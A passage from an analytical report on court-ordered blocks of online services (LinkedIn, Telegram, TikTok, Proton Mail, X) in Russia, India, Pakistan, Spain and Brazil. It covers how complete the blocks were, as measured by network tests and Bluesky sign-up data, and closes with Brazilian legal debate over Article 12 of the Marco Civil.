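| Telegram, Moscow (2018) | Hand over encryption keys | Internet providers | April 2018 to June 2020 | Regulator lifted it |
| TikTok, Madras (2019) | Protect children from obscene videos | App stores | About a week | Same court lifted it |
| TikTok, Peshawar (2021) | Remove "immoral" videos | Internet providers | 21 days | Same court lifted it |
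| TikTok, Sindh (2021) | Remove "immoral" videos | Regulator's order | Days | Same court lifted it |
| Telegram, Madrid (2024) | Stop piracy and identify the uploaders | Internet providers | None | Same judge withdrew it |
| Proton Mail, Karnataka (2025) | Stop abusive emails | Government blocking procedure | None reported | Appeal pending |

### LinkedIn stays out of Russia

Since September 2015, Russian law has required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. LinkedIn, the American professional network, was probably the first company to face enforcement, according to Hunton's *Russia Set to Block Access to LinkedIn* (2016), a law firm's note. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, sued LinkedIn in Moscow and won on 4 August 2016. Hogan Lovells' *Moscow court upholds ruling to block LinkedIn in Russia* (2016) reports from the text of the ruling that LinkedIn's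 representatives did not attend the hearing. The court also found that LinkedIn was processing information about people who had never registered on the site.

LinkedIn had no office in Russia but ran a Russian-language version of its site. The court took this as a sign that LinkedIn was targeting the Russian market, so the law applied, according to *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This reasoning was simpler than that of Moraes in Brazil, who relied on X's local firm.

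LinkedIn did take part in the appeal. Its lawyer argued that LinkedIn Ireland, not the American company, was responsible for the data of users outside the United States (TASS, *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn*, 2016). The company also complained that Roskomnadzor had written to its American office. Facebook's Brazilian firm had made much the same argument about WhatsApp, with the same weakness. The argument may explain why LinkedIn did not answer the first letters, but the company plainly knew what Russia wanted by the time its lawyer was in court.

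The Moscow City Court rejected the appeal on 10 November. Roskomnadzor then entered LinkedIn in a register of sites that break the data law. Telecoms operators must block a listed site within three business days, and the block on LinkedIn began on 17 November. *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling* (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016) reports that LinkedIn had more than 6 million registered users in Russia and that the Kremlin said President Putin did not plan to interfere.

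LinkedIn could have complied by moving the data. IAPP points out that Microsoft had passed a Roskomnadzor inspection under the same law that year. Microsoft was buying LinkedIn at the time, so LinkedIn's future owner already knew how to satisfy the regulator. LinkedIn seems to have decided that Russia was not worth the cost or the risk to its users, although it reportedly wanted to talk to Roskomnadzor before the block.

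Many observers thought Roskomnadzor had picked LinkedIn to strengthen its position in talks with other companies, according to an article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2016). If so, there is little sign that it followed through. Facebook and Twitter stayed available until 2022, and Roskomnadzor gave different reasons for blocking them, such as false information about the war in Ukraine.

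No public report shows that LinkedIn has returned to Russia. In September 2026 it applied to register two trademarks there, according to Prime's *LinkedIn подала две заявки на регистрацию товарных знаков в России* (2026). Companies register trademarks to stop others from using their names, so the applications are weak evidence that LinkedIn plans to return.

### Telegram outlasts its first Russian ban

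In 2017 the Federal Security Service (FSB) asked Telegram for the keys needed to decrypt its users' messages. A 2016 law required internet companies to supply such keys, and the FSB said that terrorists had used the app to prepare the 2017 bombing of the St Petersburg metro. Telegram refused. It was fined 800,000 roubles (about US$14,000) in December, and in March 2018 it failed to persuade the Supreme Court that the FSB's demand was illegal.

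Roskomnadzor sued to block Telegram on 6 April 2018, two days after its deadline for compliance. Meduza's *Russia's federal censor sues to block Telegram* (2018) reported that Telegram's representatives told the press they could not comply because the encryption keys were on users' devices. That is true only of Telegram's optional "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption, so Telegram could have helped with most of its traffic but chose not to.

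The Tagansky District Court in Moscow heard the case on 13 April without Telegram's lawyers, took less than twenty minutes, and allowed the block to start immediately, according to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2018). *От LinkedIn до Telegram*, a timeline by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, dates the ruling to 16 April, the day the block began. Roskomnadzor's lawyers said that access would return once Telegram handed over the keys, according to a copy of a news report on News Sniffer, so the block was meant to compel Telegram to comply.

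Roskomnadzor, the regulator, notified internet providers on 16 April. Pavel Durov, who later apologised quickly to the Brazilian court, showed no sign of giving in. RFE/RL's *Russian Regulator Orders Internet Providers To Block Telegram App* (2018) reported him as saying that the block would worsen the lives of 15 million Russians. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses unrelated to Telegram, but the app remained widely usable.

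Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020, saying that Durov had expressed a readiness to counter terrorism and extremism. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) says the block was lifted because attempts to enforce it had failed. Both reasons can be true, because Durov's promise let officials drop an embarrassing policy without admitting defeat. But the court had ordered the block because Telegram did not hand over the keys, and neither account mentions Telegram doing so later.

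Telegram's reprieve lasted about five years. Roskomnadzor restricted calls on the app in August 2025 and began limiting the rest of the service in February 2026, while the government pushed people towards MAX, a messaging app it had approved. By spring the block was almost complete, according to ČT24's *Aplikaci Telegram v Rusku téměř úplně zablokovaly tamní úřady*, although many Russians kept using it through VPNs. In July the FSB charged Durov in absentia with assisting terrorist activity, as Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026) reported. Roskomnadzor led this second campaign, apparently without a new court ruling.

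The state had also acquired better tools in the meantime. According to Kommersant's timeline, Roskomnadzor first slowed a service's traffic in March 2021, when it throttled Twitter. The 2020 retreat therefore shows what the Russian authorities could enforce then, and a government with stronger equipment might not have needed to retreat.

### TikTok in Madras

On 3 April 2019 the Madras High Court, sitting in Madurai, prohibited downloads of the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and told the media not to broadcast videos made with it. S. Muthukumar had brought a public interest petition, which an Indian citizen can file on behalf of the public. The judges thought that the app might harm children and that the government had a duty to prevent its misuse. They acted without hearing the company or considering the protection that Indian law gives platforms for what their users post, according to *S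 Muthukumar v. TRAI & Ors. (TikTok ban case)*, a case summary by the digital rights group SFLC.in.

India's Supreme Court declined to stop the order, the information technology ministry told Apple and Google to remove TikTok, and they did so on 16 April (Goel (2019), in *India Halts Downloads of TikTok Video App, Citing Harm to Children*). TikTok had 120 million users in India at the time. People who already had the app could presumably keep using it, but ByteDance, TikTok's owner, still put its losses at up to US$500,000 a day, according to AppleInsider's *TikTok returns to App Store in India following week-long ban*. The company had an interest in giving a high figure, but large losses are plausible because TikTok was adding users quickly in India and a download ban does the most harm to a growing app.

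On 22 April, the Supreme Court told the Madras judges that the ban would lapse unless they decided on TikTok's request for interim relief within two days, NDTV reported in *TikTok ban lifted by Madras High Court*. The judges lifted the ban on 24 April. TikTok had filed a sworn statement that it had technology to keep nude and obscene videos off the app, according to *Madras HC lifts ban on TikTok mobile app* on the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench.

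TikTok was largely describing safeguards it said it already had, so this was not really compliance. The court could have learned about them three weeks earlier by hearing the company before issuing the ban. The deadline also meant that the ban would have lapsed on the 24th if the judges had done nothing. Despite TikTok's success in court, the Indian government banned it along with dozens of other Chinese apps in June 2020.

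### Proton Mail and the abusive emails

M Moser Design Associates, a company in Bengaluru, went to court after someone sent vulgar messages about its employees to their colleagues and clients through Proton Mail, an encrypted email service based in Switzerland. Some of the messages contained doctored images and AI-generated deepfakes, according to BOOM's *Why is the Karnataka HC cracking down on Proton Mail*. In late April 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court ordered the central government to start proceedings to block the whole service. He thought its anonymity had made it a menace, and noted that people had also used it to send bomb threats.

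The judge told the government to block Proton Mail under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the provision Indian authorities use to block online material, rather than ordering internet providers to do so directly (Maktoob Media's *Karnataka HC orders Union government to block Proton Mail operations in India* quotes the wording). Going through the government left time for an appeal before anyone lost access. Proton appealed, arguing that the order exceeded the court's powers and threatened encryption (SFLC.in, *Blocking Proton Mail in India*).

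In July 2025 the government told the appeal judges that it would decide within about eight weeks. Meanwhile the judges tried a narrower remedy. According to LawChakra's *Proton Won’t Be Blocked Entirely*, M Moser would report each offending email and its sender's address, and Proton had to block that address immediately. This fits the harm far better than cutting off every Proton user in India, but a harasser can open another account, much as Allan dos Santos did on Telegram. Ambarish B reported in *Karnataka High Court orders Proton to block offensive emails* that M Moser's lawyer had already told the court that offensive emails were still arriving after an earlier round of address blocking.

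On 16 March 2026, two appeal judges barred the authorities from completely blocking Proton Mail until the next hearing. They noted that Proton did not dispute its duty to obey lawful orders. The company said it had ignored a lawyer's letter because it came without a court order, and had complied as soon as the Swiss authorities forwarded the order, according to Bar and Bench's *Karnataka High Court stays order to block Proton Mail*.

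The appeal was still open on 14 July, when the court asked the government whether foreign companies can insist that India send investigators' requests through a mutual legal assistance treaty (James (2026), in *Can Foreign Entities Insist That India Route Investigation Requests*). Under such a treaty, states pass these requests to each other. Rumble's chief executive made a similar demand of Moraes. If the Indian court accepts that companies can insist on this route, a company abroad could wait for its own government to forward a request and still count as cooperative.

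In June 2026 the Indian government blocked all of Telegram for six days, in a case linked to the resit of a medical entrance exam. Another Indian court, the Delhi High Court, upheld this administrative block on 19 June, three days after it began. Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*, says the block affected 150 million Indians. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, thinks the wording of Section 69A makes the result defensible, but objects that the judgment gives no principle for limiting the power to block.

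### A weekend in Madrid

On 22 March 2024, Santiago Pedraz, an investigating judge at Spain's national court for serious crime, the Audiencia Nacional, ordered the temporary suspension of Telegram. The broadcasters Atresmedia and Mediaset, the pay-TV arm of Telefónica and a producers' rights organisation had asked for the suspension because people were sharing pirated films and programmes on the app. The prosecutors supported the request.

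Pedraz had first tried to identify the uploaders. In July 2023 the court asked the authorities of the Virgin Islands, where Telegram was registered, for help getting the data, but never received it. He concluded that no milder measure remained. In *Telegram's future in Spain in doubt*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro (2024) point out that his order did not mention the harm to Telegram's users. Spain had an estimated 8.5 million of them, about 18 percent of the population.

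The order caused an immediate outcry. The consumer association FACUA compared it to closing the internet because some websites host pirated material. On Monday, Pedraz asked the police for a report on Telegram and on how a suspension would affect its users. DW's *Spain* (2024) described the block as on hold until the report came. The police delivered the report the same day, and by half past one that afternoon Pedraz had signed a second order withdrawing the suspension. Telegram remained available throughout, according to Piracy Monitor, a trade site.

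In his new order, Audiencia Nacional (2024), the judge defended his original decision but abandoned it. He wrote that the block had been necessary, suitable and proportionate on the Friday, but press coverage had since shown him that it would affect a great many users, which he could not ignore. Most of them had no connection with piracy. They would lose access to data they kept on Telegram, some would be unable to do their jobs, and companies that relied on the app would suffer too. He added that a block might not stop the piracy, because users could reach Telegram through a VPN or a proxy, another kind of relay.

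Pedraz insisted that the issue was proportionality, not freedom of expression. The decision is candid, but anyone could have found out on the Friday that millions of Spaniards used Telegram and that VPNs existed. Requesting the police report before issuing the first order would have avoided the episode.

He also anticipated the complaint that Telegram was defying the state with impunity. He answered that he was investigating a crime, not judging Telegram, and that he still needed information only the company could supply. He expected EU law to solve this by requiring platforms to maintain a contact point for the authorities. The broadcasters could appeal, but for the time being Telegram was not blocked and they did not have the names.

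### TikTok and the Pakistani courts

Pakistan's telecommunications regulator, the PTA, first blocked TikTok in October 2020 over content it considered immoral. It restored the app ten days later, after ByteDance promised to improve its filtering. On 11 March 2021 the Peshawar High Court ordered another block in response to a petition by 40 local residents, who argued that the app's videos violated the constitution's provisions on the Islamic code of life. The PTA told internet providers to block the app immediately, according to Global Voices' *Pakistan bans TikTok for the second time* (2021). The petitioners wanted the app blocked until it met the guidelines the PTA had issued the year before (DW's *Pakistan bans TikTok again for 'immoral content'*).

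The court lifted the block on 1 April. The PTA's representative told the judges that the regulator had discussed the problem with TikTok and that the company would have a "focal person", a named contact for complaints about content. The Peninsula reported that TikTok had agreed to appoint this person, while The News reported that it had already done so. Chief Justice Qaiser Rashid Khan ordered the PTA to keep immoral material off the platform and to report back by 25 May, according to Dawn's *PHC lifts ban on TikTok* (2021). He seemed to expect the threat of PTA action to discourage people from uploading such videos.

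Pakistani officials disagreed about the ban. Newsweek Pakistan reported that Fawad Chaudhry, the science minister, welcomed the court's decision to lift it and asked for more care with rulings that could damage the country's economic future. He wrote this after the decision, so it is not evidence that pressure changed the judges' minds.

Less than three months later, another court, the Sindh High Court, had TikTok suspended again. It revoked the order within days and told the PTA to speed up its hearings on complaints about the app. JURIST's *TikTok resumes operation in Pakistan after third ban in nine months lifted* (2021) reports no new undertaking from the company in the Sindh case.

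### What the companies gave in return

In Madras, Peshawar, Sindh and Madrid, the court that imposed the block also lifted it, so who lifted it is little help in judging which side had more leverage. The company's concessions are more informative. TikTok offered a contact person in Peshawar and a description of its filters in Madras. Both were easy to provide, and a court would struggle to tell whether they had reduced the number of obscene videos. By contrast, anyone could check whether X had blocked nine accounts in Brazil. The three Pakistani bans in nine months suggest that TikTok's promises got it back online without settling the dispute.

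A company can concede more when a regulator specifies its demands. Roskomnadzor blocked the gaming platform Roblox in December 2025, and Roblox returned in June 2026 with age groups and age checks visible to users, according to Kommersant's *Roblox снова заработал в России*. No court ordered that block, but it shows that Russian blocks can end in compliance when a company wants access to the market and finds the demand acceptable.

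Telegram kept its users without conceding anything to the Spanish court. Its large audience protected it, as WhatsApp's had in Brazil. A large service has less reason to concede if it expects the court to back down within days. However, that depends on judges responding to public outcry, and in Turkey the block on Wikipedia lasted almost three years.

Russia's first Telegram ban failed because most users could still reach the service, so Durov could refuse to hand over Telegram's encryption keys without losing much. The ban instead embarrassed the state and harmed unrelated sites.

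Russia's block of LinkedIn worked technically, but the company did not comply. Both sides could tolerate the result. LinkedIn evidently preferred losing a market of 6 million registered users to complying, and Russia lost a site that few people needed every day. A court has little leverage over a company that is prepared to leave. But if the court only wants to stop a service from operating unlawfully, the company's departure achieves that.

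These cases drew public attention because the services were famous and the orders were controversial, so they are not a random sample and can't be used to calculate a success rate. Companies that obey a regulator's first letter never reach this stage, which makes foreign platforms look more defiant than they are. Long blocks of small services are just as likely to be missed, since a minor forum can stay blocked for years without any news coverage. Permanent absence may therefore be far more common than the one LinkedIn case suggests. Kommersant counted 16 countries where authorities had restricted Telegram by July 2026, but only a few of those disputes have received much attention abroad, even though the app is prominent.

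## Network and user data: how complete the blocks were

The court's files on X show when Moraes ordered the block and when he lifted it, but not how many Brazilians could still open the platform in between. Outsiders can partly work this out from test connections, internet traffic and providers' reports to the regulator. Data from rival services help show what people did once X stopped loading.

### How outsiders measure a block

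OONI, the project whose volunteers tested Telegram in Brazil in 2022, gives people an app that tries to open websites from their own connection. The app looks up a site's IP address, tries to connect to it and records where the attempt fails. If the network answers that the site's name does not exist, or returns 127.0.0.1, an address that always points back to the user's own device, somebody has probably interfered with the lookup. If the lookup works but the connection times out, the internet provider is probably dropping traffic to the address. Since one failure can be an ordinary fault, researchers look for a sudden rise in failures that lasts over many tests.

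The results apply only to the address tested. A company's website can fail the test on a network where its phone app still works, and this mattered in Brazil.

Companies that carry traffic for many sites can instead watch for a fall in requests from a country. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, connects with more than 13,000 network providers and operates in over 330 cities, according to its *Forced offline* (2024), a summary of internet disruptions in the third quarter of that year. This method works well for a general shutdown, when nearly all traffic from a region disappears, but much less well when a court blocks one service, because people who can't open X open something else and the country's total traffic hardly changes. Cloudflare also sees requests only for sites that use its network. It presents the summary as an overview, so the summary may omit blocks that happened.

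Regulators can collect reports from providers, as Anatel did for Moraes. These reports cover many small companies whose customers never run an OONI test. But a provider can only report that it followed its instructions, not that the block worked. On the morning of 18 September 2024, for example, a Brazilian provider could truthfully have told Anatel that it was still blocking all of X's known addresses, even though its customers were reading X on their phones.

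### The first weekend without X

Moraes signed the suspension on a Friday. Carlos Baigorri, Anatel's president, told the television channel GloboNews that the agency had already passed the order on to providers, of which Brazil had more than 20,000. He said the time needed would vary by provider, but he expected all of them to be able to block X over the weekend.

In *Brazil blocked Twitter/X*, Yachmeneva examined the results of OONI network tests from 3 August to 11 October. Volunteers running the tests could mostly reach the site before the order, but failures jumped on 31 August, the day after Moraes signed it, and remained common. She lists 26 networks with signs of blocking, including those of TIM and Vivo, two of the country's main operators.

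The tests covered a tiny sample of more than 20,000 providers, but the big operators serve a large share of Brazilians, so the tests are better evidence about the typical user than about the typical provider. A small provider in the interior could have ignored the order for weeks without showing up in these data.

Providers used different methods. Some seem to have blocked X's IP addresses, and others its domain name. In early September X didn't load either way, so users would hardly have noticed the difference, but the method later determined which users regained access.

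Yachmeneva dates the end of the block to 11 October, the last day of her data. That is three days after Moraes lifted the block and two days after the slowest providers restored access, according to Global Voices. A few slow networks could explain the later date, or there may have been too few tests to date the return of access precisely.

### X reappears in September

On the morning of 18 September, Brazilians on Bluesky reported that they could open X again without a VPN, according to Congresso em Foco's *Drible de Elon Musk ao bloqueio judicial deixa provedores de mãos atadas*. Abrint, an association of Brazilian internet providers, attributed this to an automatic update of X's phone app. X had previously used fixed IP addresses, which providers could block. After the update, it ran through Cloudflare and its addresses kept changing, Abrint said in Arab News' *X update allows app to bypass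 Brazil ban*.

Only some users regained access, because some operators had blocked only X's old IP addresses, which X stopped using when it moved to Cloudflare. Brasil de Fato reported that other users still could not open X because their operators had blocked the name x.com instead, which works wherever the site is hosted. Name blocking is usually easier to defeat than IP blocking, but it was more effective in this case.

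Abrint did not know how many Brazilians had regained access to X, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Circumvents Court-Ordered Block In Brazil*. The OONI data don't provide a number either. Yachmeneva describes X as inaccessible for the whole period, which is wrong for at least part of 18 September. Her summary relies on tests of twitter.com, the platform's old web address. Users regained access through the phone app, so those tests may have missed it.

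Providers could not block X's new addresses without also blocking other Cloudflare customers, who now shared those addresses. Brasil de Fato mentions hundreds of other pages, including government portals and bank websites, and Congresso em Foco says several city governments also used Cloudflare. David Nemer, an anthropologist of technology at the University of Virginia, thought it would be impossible to order providers to block Cloudflare because thousands of Brazilian companies depended on it (Ortutay, 2024, *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users*). Abrint's members waited for instructions from Anatel.

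Moraes responded the same day. He ordered X to stop using Cloudflare, Fastly, EdgeUno and similar companies to reach Brazilian users, or pay R$5 million a day (about US$900,000). Anatel had to restore the block and report back within 24 hours, according to Almeida (2024), in *Top court justice orders X to end new blockade circumvention*. (JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* states that Moraes had halted the suspension a few days earlier, but he had only released frozen bank accounts.)

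NECN reported that Anatel had to block the servers of the three delivery networks. Doing this literally would have caused the damage that the providers feared, but Anatel found a less destructive method. It announced that Cloudflare and the providers had helped it identify how X had become available again, and that it had suggested possible remedies. Cloudflare's help was valuable because the operator of a content delivery network can tell which traffic belongs to which customer, even when customers share an address. The block of X therefore briefly depended on the cooperation of a company that was neither the court's target nor an internet provider.

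Moraes fined X R$10 million for the lapse, R$5 million for each of two days of disobedience. In his decision of 27 September, quoted by Souza (2024) in *R$ 10 milhões para voltar ao ar*, he relied on Anatel's finding that X had been available on the mornings of 18 and 23 September. He counted one day for each episode, dating the first to the 19th. Anatel had told him on 25 September that X was blocked again.

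X denied that it had returned on purpose. It told CNBC that the shutdown in Brazil had cut its staff off from the equipment that served Latin America, so it had changed network providers. X said this change caused an "inadvertent and temporary" restoration of service. A person close to Cloudflare told Ortutay that the company had done nothing specifically to help X get around the ban. Moraes and Anatel both considered X's return deliberate.

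The public evidence does not settle whether X evaded the block on purpose. A platform with users across Latin America has ordinary reasons to hire a content delivery network. But X could also have geoblocked Brazil while the providers updated their blocks, and it did not mention any attempt to do so in its statement. The second lapse looks more like an accident than the first, because by 23 September X had already named a representative and started to obey the court. It had little to gain from another morning online and stood to lose R$5 million.

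### What Russia blocked along with Telegram

Russia faced a similar problem in April 2018 and took the opposite approach. Telegram moved its traffic onto addresses rented from large cloud companies, which also hosted many unrelated businesses. Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of those addresses. Within days it had blocked between 16 and 20 million, most of them belonging to Amazon and Google. Some Russians had trouble with the calling app Viber and with Google's own services, but Telegram remained widely usable.

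The number of blocked addresses is only a rough measure of the damage, because an idle server counts as much as a shop that lost its website for a week. But the Russian figures show that a regulator can block many addresses unrelated to the service it is targeting and still fail to block that service.

Anatel avoided this outcome partly because Cloudflare helped it and partly because X did not keep evading the block. Telegram kept changing addresses to stay available in Russia, whereas X, which may never have meant to evade the block, agreed to obey the Brazilian court three days after it first reappeared. The Brazilian case is therefore weak evidence that providers could have kept X out if it had moved to new shared addresses every week.

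### Half a million new accounts on Bluesky

Bluesky works much like X, but anyone can download its users' posts, likes and follows, so researchers can study the arrival of Brazilians without asking the company for data. Bluesky was still small before the block. In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024) collected data from about 5.5 million accounts in April 2024, so even a modest share of X's Brazilian users moving there would have changed it noticeably.

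Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Bluesky* that people created nearly half a million accounts shortly after the ban. The great majority used Portuguese, which suggests that they came from Brazil. Half a million is about 2 percent of the 22 million Brazilian users that Sergio Moro cited at the Senado Federal hearing. The true share was probably higher, since the researchers do not say how many days they counted and people may have kept arriving afterwards. Some Brazilians may also have opened accounts before the ban and only started using them in September.

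Telegram claimed 1.5 million new users during the December 2015 WhatsApp block, a similar share at about 1.5 percent of WhatsApp's Brazilian users. But Telegram had a reason to advertise its growth, while anyone can check the Bluesky figures against public data.

Two other studies found the same surge in different kinds of activity. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) studied *starter packs*, lists of up to 150 accounts that a newcomer can follow with one click. They downloaded all of Bluesky's public data on 1 January 2025 and combined it with a live record of changes since June 2024, so they could also see packs that users later deleted. Packs with Portuguese descriptions spiked around the ban, before English ones became dominant in the autumn. This suggests that the Brazilians who joined were trying to rebuild their circles of contacts, not just reserving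 usernames.

In *A Blue Start*, Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger set of accounts and found spikes in new accounts, follows and starter packs when Brazil banned X. They collected most of their data in late October 2025, more than a year later, so they could not see packs that users had deleted or follows they had undone by then. To protect users' privacy, they removed the packs' names and descriptions from the published data, so other researchers cannot use them to pick out the Portuguese packs.

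| Study | Data | Change around the ban | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seckin and colleagues | Bluesky activity, August 2023 to February 2025 | Nearly 500,000 new accounts, mostly Portuguese | No data from X |
| Balduf and colleagues | 25 million users, 810 million posts and 1.55 billion follows by the end of 2024 | More users and activity, and a spike in Portuguese starter packs | Language of the packs does not show where users live |
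| Smith and colleagues | 39.7 million accounts, 2.4 billion follows and 365,842 starter packs by October 2025 | Spikes in new accounts, follows and starter packs | Deleted packs and undone follows are missing |

### How many newcomers stayed

Seckin and colleagues tracked the posts, reposts, replies and likes of everyone who joined Bluesky during the Brazilian wave. The group's activity rose suddenly and then declined. The researchers conclude that most of the group "likely" left Bluesky and went back to X after the service returned on 8 October.

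Brazilians who became less active on Bluesky after the block ended likely returned to X, but the researchers could not see their activity there. A second group in the same study makes the conclusion less certain. These users, most of whom wrote in English, joined Bluesky in mid-October after X announced that people could see posts by users who had blocked them. Their activity also rose suddenly and then declined, although no court had blocked and then restored their access to X. Many people try a new social network for a few days and lose interest, so some of the Brazilians would have left Bluesky even if the block had continued.

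Others stayed, or at least came back occasionally. Activity increased in all the groups after the October change at X, including the group that had joined because of the ban. But the study doesn't give the percentage of the Brazilians who were still active by the end of the year.

The totals for accounts and follows can't supply that percentage, because people who stop using a social network rarely deactivate their accounts or unfollow anyone. Smith and colleagues found that owners had deactivated only about 363,000 of Bluesky's 39.7 million accounts, less than 1 percent. Balduf and colleagues found that 94 percent of follows made through starter packs were still in place at the end of 2024, although only about 10 percent of all registered users were active on an average day in December. A Brazilian who opened an account on 31 August, followed 50 people and never returned after X came back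 would still be counted in both totals.

These studies also do not count people who moved to other services, such as Instagram, or who spent September without a replacement for X. The half million newcomers to Bluesky are therefore the minimum number of people who looked for an alternative, and the other 21.5 million were not necessarily still using X.

### VPN demand

Demand for VPNs in Brazil rose after the order, but this is poor evidence of how many people continued to use X. VPN companies usually publish percentage increases in sign-ups or searches without giving their number of customers. If a company that normally gets 1,000 new Brazilian users a day reports a tenfold increase, it is gaining an extra 9,000 a day. At that rate, it would take almost four months to gain a million extra users. Viber's percentage claim during the WhatsApp block has the same weakness.

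Some of the demand for VPNs may have had little to do with X. In the few hours before Moraes dropped his order to remove VPN apps from stores, anyone who used one for work, or thought they might need one later, had reason to install it. Others may have installed one for X and then decided not to risk the R$50,000 fine. A person who tries three VPNs can also count as a new customer at each.

X could provide better evidence by comparing how many regular Brazilian accounts logged in before and during the block, wherever they appeared to be connecting from. But X has an interest in how people interpret such a figure, and could publish only the part that suits it.

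### Readers of Turkish Wikipedia

The WhatsApp blocks were too short for volunteers to run many tests or for users to change their habits. Turkey's block of Wikipedia lasted almost three years, so it provides much better evidence of whether users return after a block ends.

The Wikimedia Foundation put monthly views at more than 150 million in March 2022, two years after the block, which suggests that the audience returned in large numbers. That figure alone doesn't show how far readership fell in 2017 or whether it fully recovered.

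Page views by country leave out people in Turkey who read the site through a VPN, so they exaggerate how many readers the block shut out. Views of the Turkish edition include those readers, but they also include Turkish speakers in countries such as Germany, where the site wasn't blocked, which could make the block look weaker than it was. They also leave out people in Turkey who read the English edition. Both measures count views rather than people, and one student writing an essay can open 40 articles in an evening.

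Wikipedia was better placed than X to win back its audience. Readers had no real alternative to it, as the Constitutional Court had accepted, so they had not built up contacts on a rival during the block.

### Losing most users or all of them

No block with good measurements was complete. Some people kept using X while it was blocked, others got it back for a morning just by updating an app, and Telegram kept most of its Russian users in 2018. These data support a weaker version of what critics of blocking often argue, which is that it doesn't work because determined users will always find a way around it.

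But an incomplete block can still seriously hurt a company that depends on advertising. Suppose a fifth of X's Brazilian users had continued throughout the block, which is a guess. X would still have lost more than 17 million users. It would probably also have earned less from the remaining 4.4 million, because a user who appears to be abroad is worth little to a Brazilian advertiser.

The same 4.4 million people would have been a much bigger problem for Moraes's other aim, keeping extremist material from voters. The people most willing to risk a fine to stay on X may well have included those whose posts worried him most. An organiser could also copy material from X to WhatsApp or Telegram, where people who had lost access to X could still see it. None of the studies measured how much of this material reached voters, so the number of people who lost access is a poor guide to whether the block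 protected the election.

Defenders of blocking go too far when they treat X as proof that blocks work well enough. The Russian authorities had legal power over every provider in the country and were willing to disrupt millions of unrelated addresses, yet most Telegram users stayed online. A blocked company loses more or less of its audience depending on whether providers can distinguish its traffic from other traffic, and on how hard the company tries to prevent that. X was an easy target for the first two and a half weeks because it used a recognisable name and fixed addresses.

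The Bluesky data also suggest that the block did less lasting damage to X than its managers might have feared. If most of the Brazilians returned to X after 39 days, the company could perhaps have held out longer without losing them for good. Its managers could not have known this in September 2024, when they saw half a million people join a competitor and had to decide whether to wait.

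## Legal analysis: when a court may block a whole service

Brazilian courts have ordered blocks on WhatsApp, Telegram, X and Rumble without settling which law allows this. The internet statute that judges usually cite is Article 12 of the Marco Civil. It lists four penalties for companies that break the rules in Articles 10 and 11 on handling users' data and communications: a warning, a fine, a suspension and a prohibition. The fine can reach 10 percent of the corporate group's Brazilian revenue in its last financial year. The third penalty is "temporary suspension of the activities that involve the acts" described in Article 11, according to the Portuguese text reproduced by ITS (2017), a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, and the fourth is a prohibition of the same activities.

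Article 11 requires companies that collect, store, keep or process records, personal data or communications in Brazil to respect Brazilian law, including users' right to privacy.

### Two readings of Article 12

Marcel Maia Montalvão, the judge in Lagarto who blocked WhatsApp in May 2016, read the penalties broadly. According to The Rio Times, he held that the Marco Civil lets a judge block a service for disobeying a court order. Article 10 gives this reading some support. Under that article, investigators obtain records and messages through a court order, so a company that ignores such an order has arguably broken the article itself.

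On the narrow reading, Article 12 protects users from companies that misuse their data. WhatsApp argued this in 2017. Advocacia-Geral da União's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade N° 5527* (2023), a brief by the federal government's lawyers defending the article as constitutional, similarly describes suspension as a penalty for providers that violate privacy or the secrecy of communications. The broad reading is odd here because it punishes a company for keeping messages secret, even though the rule exists to protect that secrecy.

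Supporters of the narrow reading also point out that Article 12 suspends activities, not services. This distinction only helps a company whose app can run without the suspended activity. If an app secretly sold its users' locations, a judge could stop the company from collecting locations and leave the app running. But a messaging app can't work without handling communications, so suspending that activity closes the app. The main dispute is therefore about which breaches justify the penalty.

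The national judges' association, Associação dos Magistrados Brasileiros, proposed a compromise to the STF: a judge could suspend or prohibit a service only after a warning and a fine had failed. This would stop judges from starting with a block, but it wouldn't help a company that has ignored the fine because it cannot comply.

Judges can also rely on their general power to enforce orders under Article 139, IV of the Code of Civil Procedure. In 2023 the full STF accepted that judges may use this power to take away a debtor's passport or driving licence if the measure is proportionate. Zanin (2024) relied mainly on this power in the X case. He quoted the words "temporary suspension" from Article 12 but said only that a judge may suspend certain activities, leaving out the link to data handling, which is the disputed part.

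### The two WhatsApp cases in the STF

Two political parties took the question to the STF in 2016. The Partido da República brought ADI 5527, which challenges the suspension and prohibition penalties in the Marco Civil. Its petition, Partido da República (2023), gives the orders from Teresina, São Bernardo do Campo and Lagarto as the reason for the case.

The PPS, now called Cidadania, brought ADPF 403, a type of case that can challenge court decisions for violating fundamental rights. Moncau's case summary, *Supreme Court, Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403/2016*, describes it as also challenging Article 12. The Supremo Tribunal Federal, however, quotes a different request, for a ruling that no court may suspend WhatsApp. Lewandowski provisionally lifted the July 2016 block in this case.

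Brazil's prosecutors general, who advise the STF in such cases, have disagreed. Raquel Dodge supported judges' power to block WhatsApp. Gazeta's *No STF, Whatsapp compara bloqueio judicial de aplicativo a censura* reports her view that a block did not violate free expression, because users could switch to competitors such as Telegram and the rest of the internet stayed available. WhatsApp replied that 120 million people had lost their chosen means of communication at once. By 2020 the office had changed its position, and Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403/SE* (2020) called a block on WhatsApp disproportionate and a violation of the freedom to communicate. Four years later Paulo Gonet Branco supported the suspension of X, which is compatible with the 2020 opinion because X was able to obey the court's orders.

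### What Weber and Fachin held

In May 2020, Justice Rosa Weber, in charge of ADI 5527, and Justice Edson Fachin, in charge of ADPF 403, cast votes that would have stopped judges from blocking WhatsApp for failing to decrypt messages.

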